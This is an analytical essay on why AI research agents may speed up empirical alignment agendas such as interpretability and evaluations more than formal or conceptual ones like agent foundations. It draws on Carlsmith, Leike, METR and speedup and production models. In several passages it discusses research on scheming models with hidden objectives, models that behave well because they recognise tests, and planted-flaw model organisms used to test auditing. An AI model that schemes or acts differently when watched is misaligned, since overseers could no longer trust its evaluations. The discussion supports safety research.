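# Unequal Returns to Automated Research Labor Across Alignment Agendas

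## AI research labor and the agendas it can serve

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users want. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that the usual definition covers a system's motives but not its knowledge or morals, so an aligned system might try to follow instructions and be too stupid to succeed, or it might faithfully help a scammer. Researchers work on alignment through many agendas, or lines of research, each with its own problem, methods and standards of success. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments at the leading AI companies, which hope agents will take over a large part of alignment research as well. This automated labor may help some agendas a great deal and others hardly at all.

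### The agendas

Much alignment work consists of changing how a model is trained and checking whether its behavior improves. In inoculation prompting, for example, researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave in general. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, includes this technique among its roughly 70 entries and is also the source of the other projects described here.

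Interpretability is the study of what a model computes between its input and output. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark looked inside language models to see how they add two numbers, and concluded that the models use trigonometry. Researchers hope similar methods could expose a hidden goal before a model acts on it.

Evaluations test what a model can do or what it tends to do. METR, a non-profit, gives AI agents tasks that would take a skilled person a known length of time and measures how long a task each agent can complete. Other evaluations look for deception, or for signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested.

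In alignment research, model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it and test remedies, much as biologists study disease in mice and fruit flies. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave broadly, and Edward Turner and colleagues built model organisms of that effect.

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. One proposal, debate, has AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on controversial claims and found that it helped people assess them.

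Agent foundations is the search for clear concepts and mathematical definitions of things like agency, decision and abstraction, which its researchers think any plan for aligning a very powerful system will need. In the standard theory of universal artificial intelligence, for instance, the agent stands outside the world it acts on. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter worked out formally what goes wrong when the agent is part of that world. A project like theirs needs hardly any computing hardware, and no experiment on a current model would show whether it had formalized the right thing.

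Roughly, interpretability, evaluations and model organisms are empirical work, which experiments can check. Agent foundations combines formal work, which proofs can check, with conceptual work, where people have to judge the argument. Scalable oversight includes all three kinds of work.

### Labor that compute can buy

AI research labor is research done by AI agents, and it uses compute, the processor time needed to run models. An agent here is a language model with access to tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the output and choose its next step. A company can double this labor by running twice as many copies, provided it has enough chips.

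*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and that the number was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the human workforce doubles in a little over three and a half years.

Agent labor at OpenAI grew much faster than this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model usage a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures show how quickly the supply of agent labor can expand, but they do not mean that OpenAI's research output had quadrupled, because an agent-workday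 measures running time, not what the agent got done.

Compute is also easier to redirect than people are. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined work on its new model Astra to more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These processors were running training and experiments rather than research agents, but the flexibility is similar. Whoever controls a pool of compute can move it from interpretability to decision theory in an afternoon, far faster than a researcher could retrain, provided that agents can do useful work on the new agenda.

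### The plan to automate alignment research

The plan to use AI for alignment research predates AI research agents. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed that the field aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system good enough and aligned enough to speed up the research that would align its successors. This would not require solving alignment for arbitrarily powerful systems.

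In 2023 OpenAI made this the goal of a new Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. Transformer quotes the team's aim of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike and Sutskever reasoned that existing alignment techniques depended on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the field needed breakthroughs.

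The Superalignment team later collapsed, but the plan survived. Leike moved to Anthropic to lead its Alignment Science team, where he has described the task as building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this "much easier" than aligning a superhuman system directly. Joe Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, has argued that automation will be crucial to safety. Much of the case for automation is about speed. If agents accelerate capabilities research while alignment research stays at human pace, alignment researchers fall further behind with each generation of models.

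OpenAI now gives alignment as one of its reasons for automating research. An automated AI researcher, the company writes, "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." This is plausible for an agenda that uses the same skills as ordinary machine learning, such as training a model, measuring it and retraining it, but it is much less clear whether it holds for agent foundations.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are better at producing claims that sound right than claims that are right. An experiment can sometimes catch this fault, but a human reader has to catch it when there is no experiment to run.

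### How far automation has come

When Transformer's article appeared in 2026, models could already take a description of an experiment and, with some supervision, write the code, run it and plot the results. Companies were using models to interpret the internals of other models and to monitor their written reasoning. Anthropic had built agents that audit new models for misbehavior, though these agents had many limitations. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton have proposed a four-level scale for automating alignment research. Transformer placed all of this work at the first level, where people write the overall procedure and AI does parts of many tasks.

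The companies' more recent figures are larger, and all are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) credits its model Claude with more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, though, and often the junior part. Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out a task someone else has specified, working out how to reach a given goal, and deciding which problems deserve attention.

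OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same post, however, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks (measured by how long they would take a person) that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own post at the same time, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules.

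It is hard to tell from any of this how much faster research goes as a result. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate this from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, and assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, which depends heavily on the assumption about code quality.

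Surveying researchers does not resolve this question. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in a risk report, METR (2026) judged that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

These measures are also limited because they cover all of a company's research, most of which is not alignment research. OpenAI does sort its agents' output by type of activity, including deciding what to work on, building and running experiments, and communicating the findings. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August it had grown further, as had technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Counting text output probably understates planning,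 since a good plan can fit in one paragraph while the code to carry it out can run to thousands of lines. Even so, most of the work OpenAI's researchers were getting from agents by the summer of 2026 was the kind that experimental projects need in large amounts.

### Where the human researchers work

Human labor was already unevenly spread across alignment agendas before AI agents arrived. Arb Research estimated the number of full-time equivalents behind most of the agendas in its 2025 review. A selection of these estimates follows.

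| Agenda | Type of work | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models through training) | Training | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering of models | Interpretability | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's activity into readable features) | Interpretability | 50–100 |
| Capability evaluations | Evaluations | 100+ |
| Scheming evaluations | Evaluations | 30–60 |
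| Emergent misalignment | Model organisms | 10–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization (weaker models supervising stronger ones) | Scalable oversight | 2–20 |
| Natural abstractions (how minds form concepts) | Theory | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents (keeping goals intact through self-modification) | Theory | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Theory | no estimate |

One person can work on several agendas, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. They also concede that they mostly capture work on problems "you can write a paper on already", which probably makes the more speculative agendas look smaller than they are.

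McAleese used a different method, assigning each organization to a single category, and found the same imbalance. His table of active organizations totals 122 full-time equivalents in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 8 in agent foundations. Agent foundations would have had 18 if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known organization doing such work, had not closed its technical program in 2024. The method is crude because it puts all 40 of the people he counts at Anthropic under interpretability and all 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute under evaluations. He also describes his estimates as intuitive guesses, and one reader argued from his past revisions that he might be undercounting the field by 50 to 100%. But errors of that size would not close the gap between agent foundations and either of the other two fields, which is more than ten to one.

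The field leans heavily toward empirical work even before anyone allocates agent labor. If one more unit of that labor produces more progress in interpretability or evaluations than in agent foundations, whoever divides compute among agendas could offset the difference by giving more to the agendas that gain less per unit, or exploit it by giving more to those that gain more. Knowing the returns would not be enough to choose, since a low return could be a reason to give more compute to an agenda the field cannot do without, or a reason to leave that agenda to people.

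## What separates empirical from conceptual alignment work

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) offers the most useful definition of empirical and conceptual alignment work. It sorts research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Whole agendas don't fit neatly under either label, because interpretability researchers also argue about concepts and much of agent foundations is mathematics that a patient reader can check line by line.

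### Experiment, proof and argument

Carlsmith starts with what he calls "number go up" domains, where a clear metric determines whether the work succeeded. His main example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Alignment researchers can sometimes work this way, for instance when they try to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks.

Most science cannot be judged by a single number. Reviewers of a biology paper ask whether the experiment was good, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith calls this "normal science" and thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating it, because researchers can repeatedly test their ideas against the world and can check their arguments with formal methods (mathematics and logic). Sciences with too little repeated testing or too few formal methods tend to struggle. Economists,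 for example, often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to existing data. Alignment researchers who experiment on AI models are much better placed, since they can examine both a model's behavior and its internals, and run tests at computer speed.

Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, is research that experiments and formal methods do little to evaluate. People assess it mainly by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. Human judgement is still somewhat reliable in these fields. Philosophers, for instance, often agree about which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers.

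Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research is far from ordinary usage. The theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, since it changed what physicists meant by space and time. But it does not count as conceptual research on Carlsmith's definition, because physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and compare his predictions with observation.

Carlsmith's definition also depends on timing, because research counts as conceptual if no test is available by the time someone needs to evaluate it. A forecast about 2040 can be checked in 2040, but that does not help someone who has to act on it now. Work can leave the category as tests become possible. For example, Carlsmith lists the original 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual, and researchers have since run experiments on whether debate helps judges.

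AI may do conceptual work well. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and he points out that conceptual research never has to wait for an experiment to finish. He worries that people may be unable to tell good output from bad, which would make it hard to train a model to do better or to trust what it produces.

Carlsmith counts both mathematics and experimental research as normal science. It makes more sense to separate them when asking which agendas gain from cheap AI labor, because a proof needs no experiment and a computer can check a proof written out in enough detail. It also makes sense to treat "number go up" research as an especially convenient kind of experimental research. This leaves three categories: empirical work, which experiments can check; formal work, which proofs can check; and conceptual work, which only human judgement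 can check.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Leike draws a different line, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described fuzzy tasks as ones that "might not have one crisp, correct answer". A supervisor usually has no access to the truth about them and has to build proxies for it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of this distinction. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree, as they often do about the implications of a research paper. The distinction is a matter of degree.

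Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. It is hard to specify exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but people recognize a bus when they see one. The researchers worry about the narrower class of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

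The word "systematically" matters in that definition. A company could reduce random mistakes by averaging the answers of ten reviewers, but if the reviewers all tend to make the same mistake, asking ten produces more confidence in the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that tasks with this problem would leave undetected errors in automated alignment research.

The three schemes often agree, but they can classify the same task differently because they use different criteria. Carlsmith considers which tools a reviewer has, Leike whether anyone can say clearly what success would be, and Bowkis and colleagues whether people are good at judging it. Interpreting an experiment is a fuzzy task, yet Carlsmith would usually count it as normal science, because a reviewer who doubts the interpretation can run another experiment. A forecast of the year in which AI will automate research has a clear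 criterion of success, but evaluating it today is conceptual work.

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves traveled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of expert judgement that was wrong for a long time, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Judgements about the aether were hard to supervise, but its existence was still an empirical question, and experiments eventually showed that the experts were wrong.

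The physicists could wait for those experiments, but alignment researchers may not be able to, because if they wrongly conclude that a system is safe, its developer may deploy it before anybody finds the mistake. This is why Carlsmith's condition about timing is important. If a question will take ten years to answer by experiment and the decision is due next spring, the question is conceptual for practical purposes.

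### Does only ease of verification matter?

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay called the three groups a distraction and said he should have directly discussed whether progress is easy or hard to verify. The commenter argued that some people are good at working out what is going on from hints and indirect evidence. In a science like geology, they can then collect more and more direct evidence for a theory such as plate tectonics, until the doubters have to give in. Philosophers, in the commenter's view, have no such way to end an argument, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise to senior positions and hire others like themselves.

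Carlsmith replied that he was happy to say ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but we still have to explain why some things are easier to verify than others. He thinks experimental feedback and formal methods are among the most important factors.

His reply seems right, because tasks can be hard to verify for unrelated reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post, compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader wanted to separate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to verify from the other hard ones, and expected AI to automate them much sooner.

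Some alignment work is hard to verify but can still be tested by experiment. Suppose the usual way of pre-training a model, the first and largest stage of its training, tended to produce scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Researchers would then want to try many other ways of pre-training, and Carlsmith notes that such experiments could quickly use a lot of compute. Someone with enough compute could still run them and look at the results. A proposed definition of agency is different, since there may be no experiment that would test it. Calling both tasks "hard to verify" hides this difference, which matters when deciding how to divide up compute.

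Another commenter made the opposite objection, that Carlsmith underrated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signaling chemicals, but some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating both measurements would only have produced the same two numbers. The commenter thought the faster figure really measured how long the chemicals took to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that resolving the conflict required noticing that researchers had wrongly assumed the chemicals left mainly by reabsorption.

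Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking. But his definition concerns evaluation, and once someone suggests that the chemicals drift away first, biologists can probably test the suggestion.

The commenter was not satisfied, with good reason. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but has no comparable way to check a claim that it has overlooked nothing. Carlsmith answered that the same difficulty arises when a company asks an AI for a better model design, so it gives no special reason to think alignment research is harder to automate than other research. That comparison is fair as far as it goes, but the empirical project still includes a conceptual task, because somebody has to judge whether the experimenters asked the right question.

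### Hard cases

Some of the work Carlsmith lists as conceptual is heavily mathematical. "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It proposes a standard for these probabilities (roughly, that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits against them at limited risk) and proves that an algorithm can meet it. The proof is formal work that a mathematician can check without having any opinion about AI.

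Choosing resistance to betting strategies as the standard for good reasoning was conceptual work. A reader could accept every line of the proof and still doubt that this standard captures good reasoning, or that aligning an AI system requires a theory of logical uncertainty. More proofs can help a little, for instance by showing that the standard has consequences everyone would want, or one that nobody would. But people would still have to decide whether the standard was the right one, so the agenda can contain a great deal of checkable mathematics and still depend most on decisions that nobody can check.

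Interpretability has the same problem, except that it uses experiments instead of proofs. Suppose a researcher writes a one-sentence description of what a feature inside a model responds to, and a second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The share of correct predictions is a score that anyone with access to the model can recompute, and improving that score is empirical work.

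Whether a high score means the researcher understands the model is partly a conceptual question. The description might predict when the feature is active without explaining what the model uses it for, but experiments can address that doubt. In one of Carlsmith's examples of empirical research, Jack Lindsey and colleagues analyzed the internal steps behind several of a model's behaviors, then intervened on the features involved to test whether they had the effects the analysis implied. But no experiment settles how much prediction and control amounts to understanding, or how much understanding would justify trusting a model with something dangerous.

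Leike (2026) is more optimistic about metrics. In *Alignment is not solved*, he calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task but argues that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of it. One is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and a separate model judges the result. He considers this the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one.

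A model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, and researchers can partly check for this. Anthropic found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated, and removed it. The final model was far less aware of evaluations and also far less misaligned on Anthropic's measures, which is some evidence that it did not behave well only because it recognized the tests. So researchers can sometimes turn part of a conceptual question into an empirical one. Leike expects this to become harder when people can no longer follow what models are doing, and he reports little progress so far on hard fuzzy tasks.

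Carlsmith counts a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues as empirical work. The study tested whether various auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. When researchers plant the objective themselves, they know what an auditor should find, so they can measure how well each technique works. Using such model organisms raises the question of how relevant the results are to models whose objectives were not planted.

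Researchers want to know, however, whether the technique would work on a model that developed a hidden objective without anyone planting it. Answering this means judging how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether the next AI system is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues give this sort of judgement as an example of one that remains fuzzy even after researchers break a safety assessment into smaller parts. Researchers can narrow the question by planting objectives in several different ways and checking whether the technique still works. They cannot test it directly without a model that they know is scheming of its own accord, and if a model schemes successfully, they will not know that it is scheming.

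### Agendas as mixtures

Each of these agendas therefore contains more than one kind of task, and probably all three. Even a task that looks crisp can require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, where an AI agent looks for ways to make another model misbehave. The agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results.

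To say that interpretability gains more from AI labor than agent foundations does is thus to make a claim about the mix of tasks in each. The table below gives examples of each kind of task and a rough judgment of which kind is more common in each agenda. The classification is the author's, and researchers in these fields would dispute parts of it.

| Agenda | Empirical task | Formal task | Conceptual task | Where most of the work falls |
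|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Alter a feature and record how behavior changes | Prove a bound on what a small network can do | Decide what counts as understanding a model | Empirical |
| Evaluations | Run a test on many models | Derive how many trials a reliable result needs | Decide whether the test predicts behavior in real use | Empirical |
| Model organisms | Train a flaw into a model and try to remove it | Prove when a defender can detect a planted flaw | Decide whether the flaw resembles one that could arise unplanned | Empirical |
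| Scalable oversight | Test whether debate helps judges find the right answer | Prove what an ideal judge could learn from a debate | Decide whether the method would survive flawed human judges | Spread across all three |
| Agent foundations | Simulate a simple agent | Prove a theorem about agents that are part of their world | Choose the definition of agency | Formal and conceptual |

The last column shows the amount of work, which can differ from its importance. Leike writes that decisions based on research taste take up a very small fraction of the time his field spends on alignment research. That may well be true, and if so, agents may be able to take over most of the hours. But choosing the wrong definition or the wrong thing to measure, even in a single afternoon, can waste a year of correct proofs or experiments.

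## What determines the return on cheap research labor

How much an agenda gains from AI labor depends on its mix of tasks and on how much labor it already has. The average return is the progress agents have made on an agenda divided by the total labor they have put into it. The marginal return is the extra progress one more unit of labor would bring, which is what matters when dividing compute among agendas.

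Suppose agents spend 1,000 workdays a week on interpretability and produce 100 useful results, while other agents spend 20 workdays on agent foundations and produce one. Interpretability has twice the average return per workday. But if researchers have already given agents the best interpretability projects, another 100 workdays might add two results there and four in agent foundations. The extra workdays would achieve more in agent foundations despite its lower average return, assuming that results in the two fields are equally valuable.

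Agents may well use up the best projects quickly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI speeds up AI research. One reason they give for doubting a runaway acceleration is that agents working alone to optimize an algorithm may soon hit diminishing returns, which they say many people have observed informally.

### Speed and value

A speedup is also different from a gain in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, about their use of AI tools in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable the respondents' work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

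METR's explanation is that people change what they work on when some tasks start to take much less time. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour. The speedup on that task is very large, but without AI she would probably never have built the dashboard, because it isn't very important to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study, developers overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that study, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the measures. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains.

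The gap between speed and value is probably wider in empirical work than in theory, although the survey did not compare alignment agendas. An experimenter can always ask an agent for another plot or for the same test on five more models, while a theorist has fewer optional extras to request.

### The share of the work agents can do

Suppose agents can do a share *p* of a project, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and they do that part *s* times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed. If the two parts follow one another, then:

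speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel. Suppose two projects would each take people 100 days, and agents work 20 times as fast as people. In the first project, agents can do 90% of the work. Those 90 days shrink to 4.5, the other 10 remain, and the project takes 14.5 days, a speedup of 6.9 times. In the second project, agents can do 30% of the work, so it still takes 71.5 days, a speedup of 1.4 times.

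Increasing the agents' speed to 40 times human speed raises the first project's speedup from 6.9 to 8.2 but barely changes the second's, which could not exceed 1.43 even with infinitely fast agents. To go much faster, the second project needs agents that can do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of AI research, in which better technology both increases the amount of research each unit of compute can produce and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

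The work that agents cannot do may also limit progress across a whole agenda. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI helps to improve. Progress comes in a spurt and then stalls, unless AI also starts to help with the other. Interpretability could stall in the same way if agents made experiments very fast but could not help decide what counts as understanding a model.

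Nobody has good estimates of *p* for alignment agendas, and the values 0.9 and 0.3 are not meant as estimates for interpretability and agent foundations. A theory project that consists mostly of proofs could have a high *p*, while an interpretability project whose main difficulty is working out what to look for could have a low one.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking agents' work. If checking the automated part of the first project took 9 days, a tenth of the time people once needed to do that part themselves, the project would take 23.5 days instead of 14.5. The speedup would fall from 6.9 to 4.3.

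### Checking the results

When agents produce a lot of work, checking can become the main constraint. In another hypothetical example, agents on each of two projects produce 200 candidate results a week, and 10% are correct. The first project has an automatic test that researchers can run on every candidate, so they find all 20 correct results. The second project relies on experts who can read 10 candidates a week, so they find about one correct result a week.

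If both projects double their agents, the first finds 40 correct results a week and the second still finds about one. The marginal return on agents in the second project is zero, even though its agents are just as good.

Better agents would help the second project, although more agents do not. If 20% of the candidates were correct, the experts would find two correct results a week. They could also use an AI reviewer to choose what they read, and if half of its choices were correct, they would find five a week. But they would not know which correct results the reviewer had rejected. And if the task is hard to supervise in Bowkis and colleagues' sense, the experts will approve some results that are wrong.

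Automatic tests make mistakes too. A test that passed 5% of the incorrect candidates would let through nine of them a week along with the 20 correct ones, and doubling the number of agents would double both figures.

In other sciences, AI is already speeding up the generation of ideas more than the checking of them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, Penadés gave the problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent, which returned five hypotheses in two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. This could have saved the team years of looking for the right idea. But Penadés could recognize the answer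 only because his lab had already done the work to support it, and a team starting from the agent's list would still have had to run the experiments.

Alignment experiments avoid some of these delays, since researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. The mathematical part of agent foundations resembles the project with the automatic test if agents write their proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. But Thang Luong, who led one of Google DeepMind's mathematics projects, has warned of "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Choosing definitions still needs human judgement, so the conceptual part of agent foundations resembles the project whose experts can read only ten candidates a week.

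How hard it is to check results also varies within machine learning. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making trained models cheaper to run, where success is easy to measure, than with finding better model architectures, where testing an idea costs much more. They argue this from first principles and call for someone to document which kinds of research AI is helping most.

### Work that has to wait

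Some research takes a long time however many people work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Hiring more engineers would not make this possible, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, and each round would depend on the one before.

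Researchers who think alignment needs new theory often argue that the theory is serial in the same way. As another illustration, two agendas might each need 60 person-years of work. The first consists of 30 independent projects that each take one person two years, so 30 people can finish it in two years. The second has three steps that each take four people five years, and each step starts from the concepts developed in the previous one. The second agenda takes 15 years, and hiring another 500 people would not shorten it. If very powerful AI were ten years away, a large enough budget could get the first agenda finished in time, but not the second.

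The case for putting agent foundations in the second group rests on how mathematics and physics have sometimes developed. On this view, researchers build a field around slightly wrong concepts, and a new generation then learns it well enough to see the errors while still young enough to look for a different approach. The later steps can't be assigned in advance because nobody can yet state the questions. Work close to the behavior of current models is easier to divide, since a hundred people can observe a hundred behaviors without waiting for one another.

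How well this argument applies to AI labor depends on whether the labor is fast or only plentiful. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five AI researchers about a hypothetical company where 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The extra copies would not shorten the 15-year agenda, but the extra speed could cut it to six months if the work were only thinking and the agents could start each step without waiting for people to understand the previous one.

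Faster thinking might do less for an experimental agenda. Trammell points out that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, researchers can do more runs at once, but they need technical advances such as faster chips to shorten each run. So the serial argument favors empirical work if AI labor means many agents at roughly human speed, and it might favor conceptual work if the agents are much faster than people and good enough to work unsupervised.

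Even when work is easy to divide, agents may duplicate one another's efforts. Economists often represent this with an exponent, λ, so that *n* times as much research effort produces *n*^λ times the rate of progress. If λ were, say, 0.5, a hundred times as many agents would make progress only ten times faster. Duplication could be especially bad among copies of the same model, because they share biases. In Trammell's comparison, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and developers may learn to make them more varied.

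Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided among workers. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could run the same test on an interpretability problem that has a score, but not easily on the search for a definition of agency, which has no score.

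An agenda that is easy to divide among many agents may still be hard to divide into short tasks. Researchers can build 50 test environments at the same time, but each may take weeks. Task length matters because even OpenAI's agents often needed human help with tasks of several hours. An agenda that splits into pieces of an hour or two can use today's agents, while one whose smallest useful piece takes a month will need better ones. The value of *p* in the speedup formula therefore depends partly on how short the pieces are, and it will rise at different times for different agendas.

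### The cost of experiments

Cheap labor does not make training runs cheaper, and conceptual researchers hardly need them. The cost of experiments is therefore a reason to doubt the usual view that empirical agendas gain most.

Suppose labor becomes 20 times cheaper. A project that spends 80% of its budget on experiments and 20% on labor still pays the 80%, but its labor now costs 1% of the original budget. Its total cost falls to 81%, which makes it about 1.2 times cheaper. A theory project that spends 95% of its budget on labor now pays 4.75% for labor and 5% for everything else, which makes it about 10 times cheaper. These savings depend on AI being able to do the labor, which is in doubt for conceptual work.

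In the Forethought interviews of March 2024, five researchers guessed that 900 times as much cognitive labor, from 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast, would make AI progress only 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Their guesses were about capabilities research, and the researchers emphasized how uncertain they were.

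They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because small experiments mostly require time to write code. One of them also said that fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, uses little compute and is limited more by a shortage of talent. This matters for alignment because researchers can often make model organisms by fine-tuning, and many interpretability studies examine models that somebody else trained. Projects like these are probably far from the 80% example. Comparing many ways of pre-training a model to see whether some lead to scheming would be much closer to it.

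Researchers cannot always avoid the expense by working with smaller models. One interviewee said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Some alignment problems may also appear only in large models, in which case even a thousand cheap experiments on small ones would miss them.

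Company-wide figures suggest that experiments use a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the final training of released models took the other 10%. The estimate covers compute but not salaries, and it includes every kind of research at the company. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running research agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents and similar uses had grown a hundredfold in six months, but without the starting share, this does not show how much the company now spends on them.

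### How easily labor can replace compute

The cost example assumed that researchers would run the same experiments as before. But if labor became very cheap, they would probably put more of it into planning and run fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they could substitute labor for compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a lot more of one is not much use without more of the other.

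Economists often describe the trade with this formula:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is labor, *F* is the effective amount of research, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows. If compute stays fixed, *F* then approaches a ceiling.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates some of these ceilings, giving compute and labor equal weight. One study put the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. At about that value, unlimited AI labor could make AI progress roughly 6 times faster. A slightly higher value of 0.83 raises the ceiling to about 32 times, and at 1 there is no ceiling.

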